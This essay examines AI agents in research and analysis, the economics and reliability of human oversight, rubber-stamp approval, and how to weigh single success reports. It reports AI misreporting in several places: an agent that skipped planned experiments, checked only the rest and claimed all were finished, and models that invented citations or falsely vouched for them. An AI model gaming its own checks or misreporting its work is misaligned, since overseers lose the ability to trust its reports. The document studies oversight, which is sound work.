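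AI agents still do badly at open-ended research without a person. *FrontierPhysics* (November 2026) has 56 tasks that physicists based on their own research. Each requires an agent to review the literature, make a plan, carry it out and write a paper. The best of 26 set-ups passed 46 of 168 attempts, or 27%. Gaps in the agents' knowledge of physics mattered less than their lack of rigour and expert intuition, which were the main weaknesses.

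More detailed instructions don't solve the problem either. For *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers and listed every condition a good follow-up must meet. Nine agents attempted each follow-up, using the full list of conditions and the original paper, code and data. Software restarted the agents up to five times to review and improve their work. None of the 135 papers they produced met all the conditions.

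All-or-nothing grading makes this result look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra met 84% of the conditions on science and required materials. At that rate, a paper that had to meet 20 independent conditions would pass only about 3% of the time. A more revealing finding is that the agent was too lenient when checking its own work in 58 of the 64 runs that Lee and colleagues inspected. Claude Fable 5, for example, left four planned experiments out of its schedule, then wrote a program that checked only the scheduled experiments and reported that all 41 had finished.

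Newer models seem to invent less. Astra passed every honesty check on 11 of its 15 papers, Claude Opus 5.5 on 4 and Claude Opus 4.8 on none. Astra was also the judge, which could have helped its score. The result for Opus 4.8 seems to conflict with the shadow evaluations, in which Kirgis and colleagues found no hidden or misrepresented results in the same model's final papers. But Lee and colleagues used a stricter standard, counting any mismatch between a paper and its code as a failure. The agents in the shadow evaluations were also told to double-check their helpers' results, and they caught five false ones.

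Most scientists don't steer the model as persistently as Schwartz did. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied 1,819 academic scientists on a ChatGPT plan for researchers and found that they followed up after about a third of their requests to clarify, check or revise the answer. They did so more often when a request needed more scientific expertise. In the other two-thirds, the answer may have been good enough, the scientist may have corrected it by hand, or nobody may have checked it.

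Sometimes the model supplies the idea and the person makes it work, instead of the other way around. The physicists Giorgio Parisi and Francesco Zamponi had been stuck on a problem about how disordered materials suddenly turn rigid, and asked Claude for a solution. Its proof had many errors, but the approach was promising, and they turned it into a surprisingly simple solution (Lee, 2026, *Claude's Solution to Decades-Long Math Mystery Is 'Essentially Correct,' Physicists Say*). A non-expert would probably have either accepted the flawed proof or discarded it.

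Schwartz's role has also changed, much as Mollick's shifted from steering to commissioning. In *Claude-shaped science* (Schwartz, 2026), he explains that by October he had stopped struggling with Claude on problems he had chosen and was letting it look for ones that suited it. This produced a toolkit for exact calculations, which Claude connected to ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. At first, many of the connections were correct but unremarkable, so he brought in specialists to direct the work towards questions of interest to their fields. An ecologist can tell which questions matter but may not be able to check the calculation, so a project like this may need two experts, whereas the December paper needed one.

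## How much human oversight is needed, and whether it works

Schwartz's hours of reading were useful because he could recognise a faulty formula. Someone without his training could have spent as long on the paper and found nothing. Human oversight means that a person who answers for the result reviews, corrects, approves or stops a model's work. The oversight a task needs can be very different from the oversight it gets, and the oversight it gets may not catch the errors. For example, a memo that needs a day of checking may get twenty minutes and go to the board with its worst error uncorrected.

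### When a review pays for itself

Let p be the probability that a piece of AI work contains a serious error, d the chance that a reviewer catches the error if there is one, C the cost of an error that gets through, and R the cost of the review. On average, the review pays when

p × d × C > R

Take an error that would cost $20,000, a reviewer who catches half of such errors and a review that costs $300:

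- If 5% of the work contains an error, the review saves 0.05 × 0.5 × $20,000 = $500 on average, so it pays.
- If 1% does, it saves $100, so it doesn't.

The break-even error rate is R/(d × C), or 3% here. If the reviewer caught only one error in ten, the error rate would have to be 15% to justify the same $300. At an error rate of 5%, about 2.5% of the work still contains an error after the first review, so a second, equally good reviewer would save about $250, which is less than her $300 fee.

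How much oversight a model needs can depend more on the stakes than on the model. If wrongly closing a maternity unit would cost £2 million to reverse, a £5,000 review that catches half of such errors saves money on average if the model makes them more than 0.5% of the time. A health authority might therefore need to check a model closely even if a marketing team could reasonably use the same model unchecked. This calculation includes only financial costs, and an authority may want to be more careful than it suggests when newborns could die.

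The error rate is often the hardest number to find. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies on the use of AI to analyse public information and investigate cyberattacks. More than twenty listed invented content as a concern, but only one measured how often a complete system produced it. The rate was 4%, under favourable conditions that other researchers can't reproduce. That figure is too uncertain to show whether the review is worth paying for when the break-even rate is 3%.

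An organisation can measure its own error rate by closely checking a large sample. If 3% of memos contained a serious error, a random sample of 100 would have none about 5% of the time. Finding no errors in 100 memos is therefore only just enough to rule out a 3% error rate with 95% confidence. That assumes the check finds every error. If it finds only half, the same result rules out only rates above 6%.

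### Work that needs no edits

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, measured how often people could use AI work as it stood. Workers rated AI output for tasks from their own occupations on a nine-point scale based on how a manager would see it, where 7 meant minimally sufficient without edits. In more than 17,000 ratings, models reached that level on roughly half to three-quarters of tasks. Legal work had the lowest rate, at 47%.

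The pass rate falls quickly as the standard rises. For a task that takes a person an hour, the study's fitted curves imply that about 63% of the output was at least minimally sufficient, 52% was at least average and 28% was superior.

These figures combine results from more than 40 models, some of them small or old, and the newest date from 2025. On tasks that take people three to four hours, leading models improved from about 50% in mid-2024 to 65% in the third quarter of 2025. Mertens and colleagues estimate that they gained 8 to 11 percentage points a year over that period. If that rate had continued, they would now be between 75% and 80%.

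Even at 80%, someone has to check all the work to find the fifth that needs editing. The ratings also don't measure how much of the "usable" work contained hidden errors. A lawyer who rated a summary highly without opening the cases it cited could have missed an invented case. The figures are therefore a better guide to how much editing AI work needs than to how much review it needs.

### How much oversight people give

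The best records of how people oversee agents come from Claude Code, which in early 2026 asked users to approve each action by default but let them switch this off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, this rose to more than 40%.

The experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users (a turn is the work the agent does after one message). Anthropic thinks people move from approving every step to watching and intervening when something goes wrong. This is plausible, because someone who approves each action has less reason to interrupt.

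But people gave missing technical context or corrections in only 32% of interruptions, and in 17% they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they add context or correct the agent in about 3% of turns.

The agent also stopped to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These questions can help with problems the model recognises, but not with confident mistakes. For example, the adviser's model would have had to suspect that the newborn study covered only city hospitals before it could ask whether that mattered.

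People seem to supervise individual steps less when the work is harder. In software that other companies had built on Claude, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Claude made these classifications. Anthropic couldn't see any later review, so people may have checked the remaining actions afterwards.

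Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, but that is less reassuring for analysis than for software, because a memo that is easy to undo can lead to a decision that is hard to undo, such as closing a hospital unit.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it, leaving the rest to the model. Each message from a person led to about ten actions by the model and 2,400 words of output, which would take roughly ten minutes to read at 240 words a minute. The records don't show how much of this output people read.

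The product also makes a large difference. In June, Anthropic (2026) reported that a typical conversation producing a blog post or article took 13 rounds in its chat and office products, while a typical Claude Code session producing one contained a single human message. The Claude Code users may have edited their posts afterwards, so they didn't necessarily do less work.

Experienced users sometimes delegate less. In data from February, Anthropic (2026) found that people who had used its chat service for at least six months were more likely to work through several versions with Claude and less likely to hand over the whole task. Claude rated their conversations as successful 3 to 5 percentage points more often. They may have learned to steer Claude better, or people who were getting poor results may have stopped using the service.

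At Anthropic, AI output has grown faster than employees can read it. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, AI agents worked six hours for every hour an employee worked, and that even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) adds that agents spent 80% of session time waiting for a person.

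Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that the study doesn't discuss whether this waiting matters to the business. Leaving an agent idle may do far less harm than acting on an unread analysis. Employees have responded partly by supervising agents in bulk. The share of their sessions spent managing agents, for example by building tools to monitor them, rose from 10% to 22%.

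### Approval without attention

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code users approve 97% of the individual actions it asks about but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Nearly all the actions may be harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't necessarily mean that oversight is failing. To find out whether users were paying attention, Anthropic needed to know how they would respond to a harmful action.

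A research vendor recruited 1,053 professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, one approval request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command that could not actually run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

If a reviewer catches 13.6% of serious errors, the $300 review is worth its cost only when at least 11% of the work contains one. If the reviewer catches only 5%, that threshold rises to 30%.

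The testers may have been more careless than ordinary users, because they worked in a test environment and had no files of their own to lose. Anthropic published the result to explain why it was replacing these requests with automatic checks, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. Approving a command also takes seconds, whereas a board member might spend an hour on a memo. The decline over a session is still a concern for anyone who reviews AI analysis, since they too may read dozens of sound passages before reaching a bad one.

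Psychologists have long known that people are poor at watching for rare problems. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) cites Norman Mackworth's experiments from 1948 to 1950, in which people became markedly worse within half an hour at spotting rare signals. It also describes a 1999 flight simulation by Skitka and colleagues, in which people using an automated aid missed 41% of the problems it failed to warn them about, compared with 3% for people working without the aid.

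A 2026 study of more than 11,000 reviews of AI-written code, *Habituation at the Gate*, suggests that the same thing happens with AI agents. As reviewers gained experience with the agents, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. They may have stopped looking closely or learned which code they could trust. Counting the faults they missed would help show which explanation is right.

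An organisation can estimate its reviewers' catch rate by planting errors. If a manager changes 20 figures in a batch of memos and reviewers find 12 of them, the estimated rate is 60%. If the reviewers also found six real errors, there were probably about ten in total, so about four remain. This works only if the real errors are as easy to find as the planted ones. It is much harder to imitate the omission of a consideration that nobody thought of than to plant a wrong figure.

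### Errors that reached courts and governments

In 2023, New York lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline, filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it had replied that they were. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. Despite worldwide attention to the case, other lawyers kept making the same mistake. By the end of 2025, a database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 500 court decisions about material invented by AI.

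Deloitte, one of the largest consulting firms, had a similar failure in 2025. It wrote a report for the Australian government on a system that automatically penalises welfare recipients who don't meet their obligations. The report cited academic works that didn't exist and included a made-up quotation from a court judgment. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, became suspicious when he saw that it credited a colleague with a book she had never written. Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used an OpenAI model and agreed to repay part of its roughly A$440,000 fee.

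A basic check would have caught these errors. Spending three minutes looking up each of the report's roughly 140 references would have taken about seven hours, which is little time for a A$440,000 report. The expertise was also available, but nobody applied it to the references before publication.

The government department said that the corrections didn't change the report's recommendations, which is reassuring if the recommendations didn't depend on the false references. But if they were supposed to depend on that evidence, Deloitte should at least have reconsidered them after removing some of it.

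These cases can't show how often checking fails, because nobody has counted the briefs and reports in which it worked. They also overrepresent invented references, which an outsider can catch with a library search. A report that cites real studies but weighs them badly is much less likely to make the news.

An error reported in 2026 was harder to catch. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) drew on interviews with people at 58 companies. According to Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), a Chinese account of the interviews, one company's chief investment officer discovered that AI-generated financial forecasts rested on outdated assumptions. The arithmetic and every source could have been correct, so finding the problem took someone who knew what had changed. Huxiu doesn't name the model or say whether anyone had acted on the forecasts.

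The interviews also show that the work of reviewing AI output can fall on someone other than the person who used the AI. Some heavy users sent colleagues long AI-written material, including seven pages of instructions for an IT team. The sender may have spent seconds on it, while the recipient needed more than ten minutes to work out what it meant. Under the review rule, the sender has little reason to consider R, because the recipient does the reviewing.

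### Whether adding a person helps

The most direct evidence comes from a trial in which researchers tried to reproduce published social science. *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial, which randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results using the original data and code, look for coding errors and propose further tests. The trial ran from February to November 2024, and the AI was ChatGPT, running GPT-4 and later GPT-4o.

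| Teams | Use of ChatGPT | Could read the article, data and code | Reproduced the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 human-only | Forbidden | Yes | 94% |
| 35 AI-assisted | Optional | Yes | 91% |
| 35 AI-led | Required | No | 37% |

The success rates come from the version published in May 2026, *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*. The human-only teams also found significantly more major coding errors than the AI-assisted teams. Access to ChatGPT therefore brought no measurable benefit, and it may have made people worse at finding errors, the part of the job most like oversight. Perhaps the AI-assisted teams spent time prompting that they would otherwise have spent reading the code, or trusted ChatGPT when it found nothing wrong.

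The AI-led teams had plenty of people involved, about three researchers each, but they could see the study only through ChatGPT and couldn't compare its answers with the evidence. An executive who approves an AI summary without opening the files is in much the same position.

The 37% no longer reflects what AI can do. Claude Code reproduced Hall's original voting results exactly in January 2026, and other agents have since become reliable at this kind of work. The finding about major errors may still hold, because it concerns how people behave when they can rely on an AI, but it needs to be tested again with current models.

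Earlier experiments also found that adding a person doesn't always help. In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than whichever was better alone. The losses were mainly in making decisions, and there were gains in creating content. Margondai and colleagues caution that most of the experiments predate frontier language models and often used simple classifiers, and that the results varied enormously. The average therefore can't be used to predict how a lawyer will do with Fable 5.2.

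It is easy to see how a reviewer could make good work worse, though. Imagine that a model gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no recommendations right. The reviewer corrects five of the ten errors but also overturns eight of the correct recommendations, so only 87 are now right. If f is the chance that she spoils a correct answer, her review improves accuracy only when

p × d > (1 − p) × f

If a model gets 10% of answers wrong and a reviewer corrects half of those errors, she improves overall accuracy only if she spoils fewer than 5.6% of the correct answers. If the model gets 1% wrong and she still corrects half, the limit is about 0.5%. This calculation treats all errors alike, so a reviewer who exceeds the limit could still be worth having if she catches disastrous errors and introduces only trivial ones.

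### Do better models need less oversight?

The review rule suggests that better models need less review. If a new model lowers the error rate from 5% to 1% and nothing else changes, the $300 review is no longer worth its cost. Even without review, errors would reach the client in 1% of cases, compared with 2.5% when the old model's work was reviewed. Anthropic's employees seem to have reduced their oversight as Claude Code improved. Anthropic reports that between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, and the average number of times they intervened in a session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

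A common reply is that the remaining errors are rarer and subtler, so people are less likely to catch them. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a version of this problem in 1983, in which people must watch for automation's failures but get too little practice dealing with them because it usually works. The 1,053 testers' results fit this reply. So does a 2025 survey of 319 knowledge workers, cited by Margondai and colleagues, in which people with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking.

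There is weaker evidence that people who use AI for a task become worse at doing it themselves. After hospitals introduced AI assistance for colonoscopies, experienced doctors working without it found precancerous growths in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4% before. But the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and the study covered only 19 doctors. Some Anthropic employees worry about losing the skills they need to criticise AI-written code. Law firms in the interviews that Huxiu describes are trying to prevent skill loss by having junior and senior lawyers review AI drafts together.

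Better models don't necessarily need more of the same review, although the reply is right about reviewers. If the error rate falls to 1% and the catch rate falls from 50% to 10%, a $300 review saves only $20 on average, an even worse return than before. The client still receives fewer errors than before. Rare and subtle errors are a reason to change how people check the work, or to stop relying on the check.

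More oversight becomes worthwhile if people use the better model for more important work. If an error costs $200,000 instead of $20,000 and the error rate is 1%, errors cost an average of $2,000 per piece of work without review. Review that catches 50% of errors saves $1,000 of that, easily more than the review costs, but review that catches 10% saves only $200, which doesn't cover its cost. Raising the catch rate from 10% to 50% would be worth $800 per piece of work.

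People seem to move on to harder work as models improve. Anthropic's employees start on harder problems as soon as a new model is available, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. In January, Anthropic economist Peter McCrory said in Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) that Claude tended to struggle most with complex tasks, which made human oversight "that much more valuable". Models have improved a great deal since then, but his reasoning still applies if users keep giving them tasks near the limit of what they can do.

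Choosing a reviewer who knows the subject is one way to catch more errors. In Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions, people rated as novices at the task reached verified success, such as passing tests, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for those rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices still reached verified success 4% of the time, and experts 15%.

These ratings are partly circular, because Claude judged users' expertise by signs such as what they asked it to verify and whether they corrected it, so good oversight could itself produce a high rating. Still, the small gap between intermediate users and experts suggests that competent people can supervise much of this work without being leading authorities, although errors are easier to notice in code, which can be tested, than in a policy memo.

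Reviewers can also focus on the work where their judgement matters. People reject 39% of the agent's plans and 3% of its individual actions, which suggests that they think harder about plans. They may be rejecting many plans out of preference, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch errors. But the adviser would probably learn more from ten minutes reviewing which studies the model intends to use, and why, than from ten minutes rereading the finished text.

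### Checking the work and answering for it

Checking for accuracy means finding out whether the figures, sources and reasoning are right. Answering for a decision means having the authority to make it, giving reasons to the people it affects and accepting the consequences if it goes wrong. A researcher, a second model or an outside auditor can do most of the checking for the adviser's memo, but only the health authority can answer for closing the unit, because it makes that decision.

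The review rule applies only to checking for errors. If a model's error rate fell to one in 10,000, the authority might sensibly stop paying people to recheck its memos. Even with an error-free memo, the authority would still have to decide how much extra travel for mothers is acceptable in return for better care for newborns.

People can also be held responsible for work they haven't checked. The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* were responsible for their brief whether or not they had read the cases it cited. Hundreds of later cases show that the threat of a fine often doesn't make lawyers check. Deloitte had its fee and reputation at stake and still published the false references.

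Requiring people to approve a system's output without the means to check or reject it is unfair as well as ineffective. In 2022, the legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of algorithms. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* summarises his argument that such oversight can shift the blame for a system's failures to the person who approved its output. For example, an employee who must approve 200 recommendations a day, can't see the evidence, and can't reject one without missing a target takes the blame without having any real control.

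Palmieri and colleagues recommend that in intelligence work, AI should help collect and sort material while analysts stay responsible for verification, reporting and advice to decision-makers. They recommend this mainly because so few studies have measured the systems' errors. Better measurements could therefore justify giving AI more of the verification, but they would not change who is accountable for the decision. If the authority closes the maternity unit, its board will have to give parents facing a fifty-minute journey reasons for the closure beyond the model's recommendation.

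## How much weight a single report deserves

After hearing the adviser's story, her colleague wonders whether his own department still needs consultants. He trusts her account of the afternoon. To conclude from it that the model outperforms consultants at this kind of memo, he needs four premises:

1. The memo was good.
2. The model did the work.
3. The case is typical.
4. A consultant would have done worse.

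Each of the four claims is plausible, but the argument holds only if all of them are true. If the first has an 80% chance of being true, and each of the others has an 80% chance provided the earlier ones are true, the chance that all four are true is only 41%.

His evidence that the memo was good is that the adviser was happy with it, but she would have been just as happy if it had contained a fourth error on a subject she knows less about.

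Her corrections are one reason to doubt that the model did the work. Another is that it may have repeated someone else's analysis. OpenAI's collection of case studies, *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), describes how two computer scientists, Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan, asked GPT-5 a coding theory question they had wondered about for years. It gave several faulty arguments and falsely claimed that one of the researchers had already posted the question online and received an answer. When they challenged it, it produced an elegant, correct proof. They later learned that the mathematician Noga Alon had given the same proof in a paper nearly three years earlier.

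The health authority might not mind if the recommendation was borrowed from a good report on another region, since it could still be the right one. But the colleague then couldn't count on an equally good memo about a question nobody has written about.

The case may not be typical. If the third draft had been useless, the adviser would have written the memo herself and probably never mentioned it. The comparison with last year's consultant is also unfair, because the consultant worked without her corrections. A consultant who had heard about the ambulance service's refusal might have written a better memo than the model did.

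### Ten problems that were already solved

The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind thousands of questions, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects on a website that marks each one as open or solved. In October 2025, the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney gave ChatGPT a problem marked open, and it found a published solution. He and Mark Sellke, who was on leave from academia to work for OpenAI, then had it look for more. They found solutions to nine others and partial solutions to 11, according to Scientific American.

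eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* recounts that Sellke announced GPT-5 had identified ten solved problems that were "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then posted that it had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted the post. The Decoder explains that "open" on Bloom's site means only that Bloom doesn't know of a solution.

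Sellke's wording was accurate, but Weil overstated the claim when he repeated it. The adviser's colleague could do the same with her story if he passes it on to his director.

Weil also wrote that the problems had been open for decades, but often this wasn't because experts had tried and failed to solve them. In *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), Bloom writes that many of the Erdős problems AI has solved were obscure ones that mathematicians had forgotten. Their solutions needed only straightforward changes to well-known techniques.

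Some critics went too far in the other direction. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that GPT-5 had "simply scraped answers off the internet" and that OpenAI's path to superintelligence looked "ever fuzzier". The search was harder than that, since one solution was in a brief side comment in a 1961 paper and most of the argument was in an earlier paper in German. In another case, the published result answered a slightly different question, and GPT-5 added the missing step.

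Seven months after Olson's column, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that nine mathematicians commented on the proof. One of them, Tim Gowers, wrote that if a person had submitted it to a top journal, he would have recommended acceptance "without any hesitation". OpenAI's release of 372 results in October 2026 shocked even the most determined sceptics, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026).

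Gowers had been sceptical too, writing in November 2025 that models were not yet likely to have the main idea for solving a difficult problem. But he was describing the models he had used, so the later proof didn't make him wrong. Olson, by contrast, had used one blunder to judge where the company was heading.

A report of failure can go out of date because the next model may succeed, whereas a report of success remains evidence that the task is possible. Still, not every failure will be overcome soon. In January, the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) gave AI about a 20% chance of writing a paper fit for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal by the end of the year, and the same chance of organising a wedding for 100 guests. By August, it judged that AI had met the mathematics forecast in spirit but was still far from organising the wedding.

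### Possible or typical?

One success proves that a model can do a task. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) calls AI's contributions to research mathematics an "existence proof" in this sense. What one success indicates about the model's success rate depends on how many attempts there were and which were reported.

Suppose the model succeeds on either 10% or 60% of memos like the adviser's, and her colleague considers the two rates equally likely. The table shows how he should respond to three reports, assuming the tries are independent.

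| What the colleague learns | Chance of this at a 10% rate | Chance of this at a 60% rate | Rate it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model succeeded on a task the adviser had announced beforehand | 10% | 60% | 60%, by 6 to 1 |
| The best of ten tries was a success | 65% | 99.99% | 60%, by about 1.5 to 1 |
| One of ten tries was a success and the other nine failed | 39% | 0.16% | 10%, by about 246 to 1 |

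The figures for the best of ten are the chances of at least one success, 1 − 0.9^10 and 1 − 0.4^10. The colleague starts with a 50% chance that the success rate is 60% rather than 10%. A success on an announced task should raise that chance to 86%, while seeing the best of ten should raise it only to 61%. If he also learns that the other nine failed, he should be almost certain that the rate is 10%.

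Giving a model a second try can raise its score. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro on a set of very hard mathematics problems. The model solved 13% of the problems in each run, and 17% in at least one of the two.

Even if the adviser tried only once, her colleague may have heard about it only because it worked. If 1,000 professionals try one task each, about 100 will succeed at a 10% success rate and about 600 at a 60% rate. If only those who succeed talk about it, he will hear success stories either way. Early in 2026, while individual AI solutions to Erdős problems were going viral, a database of attempts by Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven showed a success rate of only 1% to 2%, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*.

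The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, makes a similar complaint about selective reporting. He says that people announce successes but not failures, and often don't disclose how many attempts they made, how much they helped the AI, how much computing power they used or how much of the solution was already in the literature.

Published totals also need careful reading. A Google DeepMind team had AI examine 700 Erdős problems marked as open and reported results on 13. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains that 13 out of 700 isn't a success rate for proofs, because eight of the 13 were existing solutions that the team had found and nobody had confirmed that all 700 problems were open. Quanta Magazine counts nine existing solutions.

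Researchers can avoid much of this by fixing the tasks in advance. In *First Proof* (2026), published in February, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues posed ten questions from their own research and kept the answers encrypted. Anyone could try them, so it was still hard to know how many attempts had failed. The organisers ran four AI systems themselves on the next ten problems, as *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes. At least one system produced an acceptable proof for seven of the ten, but that is a best-of-four result. In October, each system had a single run of up to 24 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved seven of ten problems and a system called ProofCouncil solved nine, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026).

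Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt each at 68 Erdős problems, with a $300 budget for each attempt. Bloom had picked the problems that seemed hardest and most interesting among those still open in August. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the other four solved none. Astra had succeeded on 70% of the First Proof problems, but the contributors had already found short proofs for those, whereas nobody had solved the Erdős ones. The Erdős test also required a formal proof in Lean, and a model may find an argument but fail to formalise it.

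The colleague therefore has to ask how similar his memos are to the adviser's. A high success rate on memos with tidy files and clear questions may not hold for a memo about a merger between two hospitals that keep their accounts differently.

A low rate can still be impressive. Astra's 3% means it solved two of the 68 problems, and Bloom chose only problems whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. By October 29, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, and many of those solutions were in OpenAI's mass release. The test's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), lists all 17, but a model's score includes only the problems it solved in Epoch's official runs, which allow one attempt and a fixed budget per problem.

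### When a speed-up is too large to doubt

There is a good argument in medicine for sometimes believing a single case. *When are randomised trials unnecessary?* (Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues, 2007) describes a child with a plastic bead stuck high in one nostril. A nurse suggested the "mother's kiss", in which someone closes the clear nostril and the mother blows into the child's mouth. When the mother tried this, the bead came loose at once.

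To measure the effect, they compare how quickly the bead came out with the treatment and without it. The treatment worked within ten seconds. If the bead had been stuck for two hours, it had stayed put for 720 periods of ten seconds. They count half a removal in that time instead of none, to avoid dividing by zero:

rate ratio = 1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ 720) = 1,440

Glasziou and colleagues suggest that an effect is probably real if the ratio is above 10 and chance would produce the result less than 1% of the time. Hidden differences between treated and untreated patients can easily produce a ratio of 2, as happened in misleading early research on hormone replacement therapy, but they rarely produce one above 10. Even so, the single case probably overstated the benefit, because people tend to report successes. In a series of 19 children, the technique worked on 15. The first case correctly showed that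 the technique could work, but one success couldn't show that the technique would fail about a fifth of the time.

The adviser's speed-up may be too small to qualify, even though three weeks is 120 working hours, 30 times as long as a four-hour afternoon. The consultant may have worked for only four or five days, which cuts the ratio to between 8 and 10. If someone then spends a day checking the adviser's memo, the ratio falls to about 3. A difference that small could arise entirely because this year's question was easier than last year's.

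A speed-up is most convincing when people know how long the work takes without AI, both sides count the same kind of time, and anyone can see that the job is finished, as with removing a bead from a nose. A proof can come close to meeting these conditions. If mathematicians have worked steadily on a conjecture for 40 years, or 480 months, and a model proves it in one month, the same formula gives a ratio of 960. An obscure problem that nobody was working on wouldn't qualify, however long it had been open.

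Schwartz's estimate of a tenfold speedup on his physics paper is right at the threshold, but it depends on his guess about how long the work would have taken without AI. The programmers in METR's trial thought AI had cut their time by 20%, but they had actually slowed down. A 20% effect is far too small to trust without a trial.

The threshold of 10 may be too low for reports about AI. Glasziou and colleagues, who were writing about medical treatments, call it a matter of judgement. On GDPval, GPT-5's speed advantage fell from 90-fold to 1.12-fold when the time spent reviewing and redoing its work was included. A report that leaves out this time can therefore show a huge ratio where there is hardly any gain.

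Even a very large effect may not show that a model outperforms an expert. Glasziou and colleagues also discuss an operation for severe heartburn, after which the share of patients with abnormal test results fell from 95% to 5%. That is enough to show that the operation works, but finding out whether it works better than drugs still requires a randomised trial. Similarly, the adviser's afternoon could show that a model can help her write a usable memo quickly. Consultants can write usable memos too, so finding out whose are better requires comparing them.

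### What the reporter knows and has read

On Christmas morning in 2025, Kevin Barreto, now a Cambridge undergraduate, announced that he and a friend, Liam Price, had used an AI model to solve an Erdős problem that no person had solved. Within hours, another user of Bloom's site pointed out that Erdős himself had solved it in a 1977 paper. Quanta Magazine reports that the pair soon solved a different problem, and nobody could find an earlier solution to that one.

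Price says he doesn't know enough mathematics to verify the solutions he gets, so Barreto helps him find mathematicians who can. Price and Barreto have since published a paper with Tao and others. A report from someone who can't judge the work may deserve a lot of weight if a competent person has checked the work. Expertise in the wrong area may not help much. For example, Guruswami and Gopalan could tell that GPT-5's proof was correct, but they didn't know that Alon had already published it.

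Incentives affect which results people publish. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a company testing an AI paper-writer can submit many papers to conferences, announce the acceptances and never mention the rejections. An acceptance then shows little about how reliably the system produces good research. Ordinary users have incentives too. The adviser may want to look resourceful, and someone who fears losing work to AI may look harder for its mistakes.

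Mollick's reports also call for some caution because he tried Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.2 before their release. Most readers couldn't repeat his experiments when he published them, and a reviewer who depends on a company for access may hesitate to criticise it. His accounts do include failures, such as the boring literature course. Access matters less when others can check the result without the model. Nobody outside OpenAI could run the model that disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture, but mathematicians could read its proof.

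Reports about unread work deserve the least weight. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people increasingly post papers of 100 to 200 pages after having AI write the proof, check it and write it up, and that "no human has read it". Such a paper shows that a model can produce a long document, but not that the proof is correct. Similarly, a manager's praise for an AI-written strategy is weak evidence of its quality if the manager has read only the summary.

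### Making a small sample more useful

An open-world evaluation may also rest on a single run, as the App Store experiment did. Kapoor and colleagues argue that this is enough for some purposes, because researchers need many runs to measure a model's average performance but only a few to find out what it can do with enough money and help. Running hundreds of long tasks would also cost too much. In an experiment at Anthropic, Claude wrote a C compiler (a program that translates C code into instructions for a computer) for about $20,000, so 100 repetitions would cost about $2 million.

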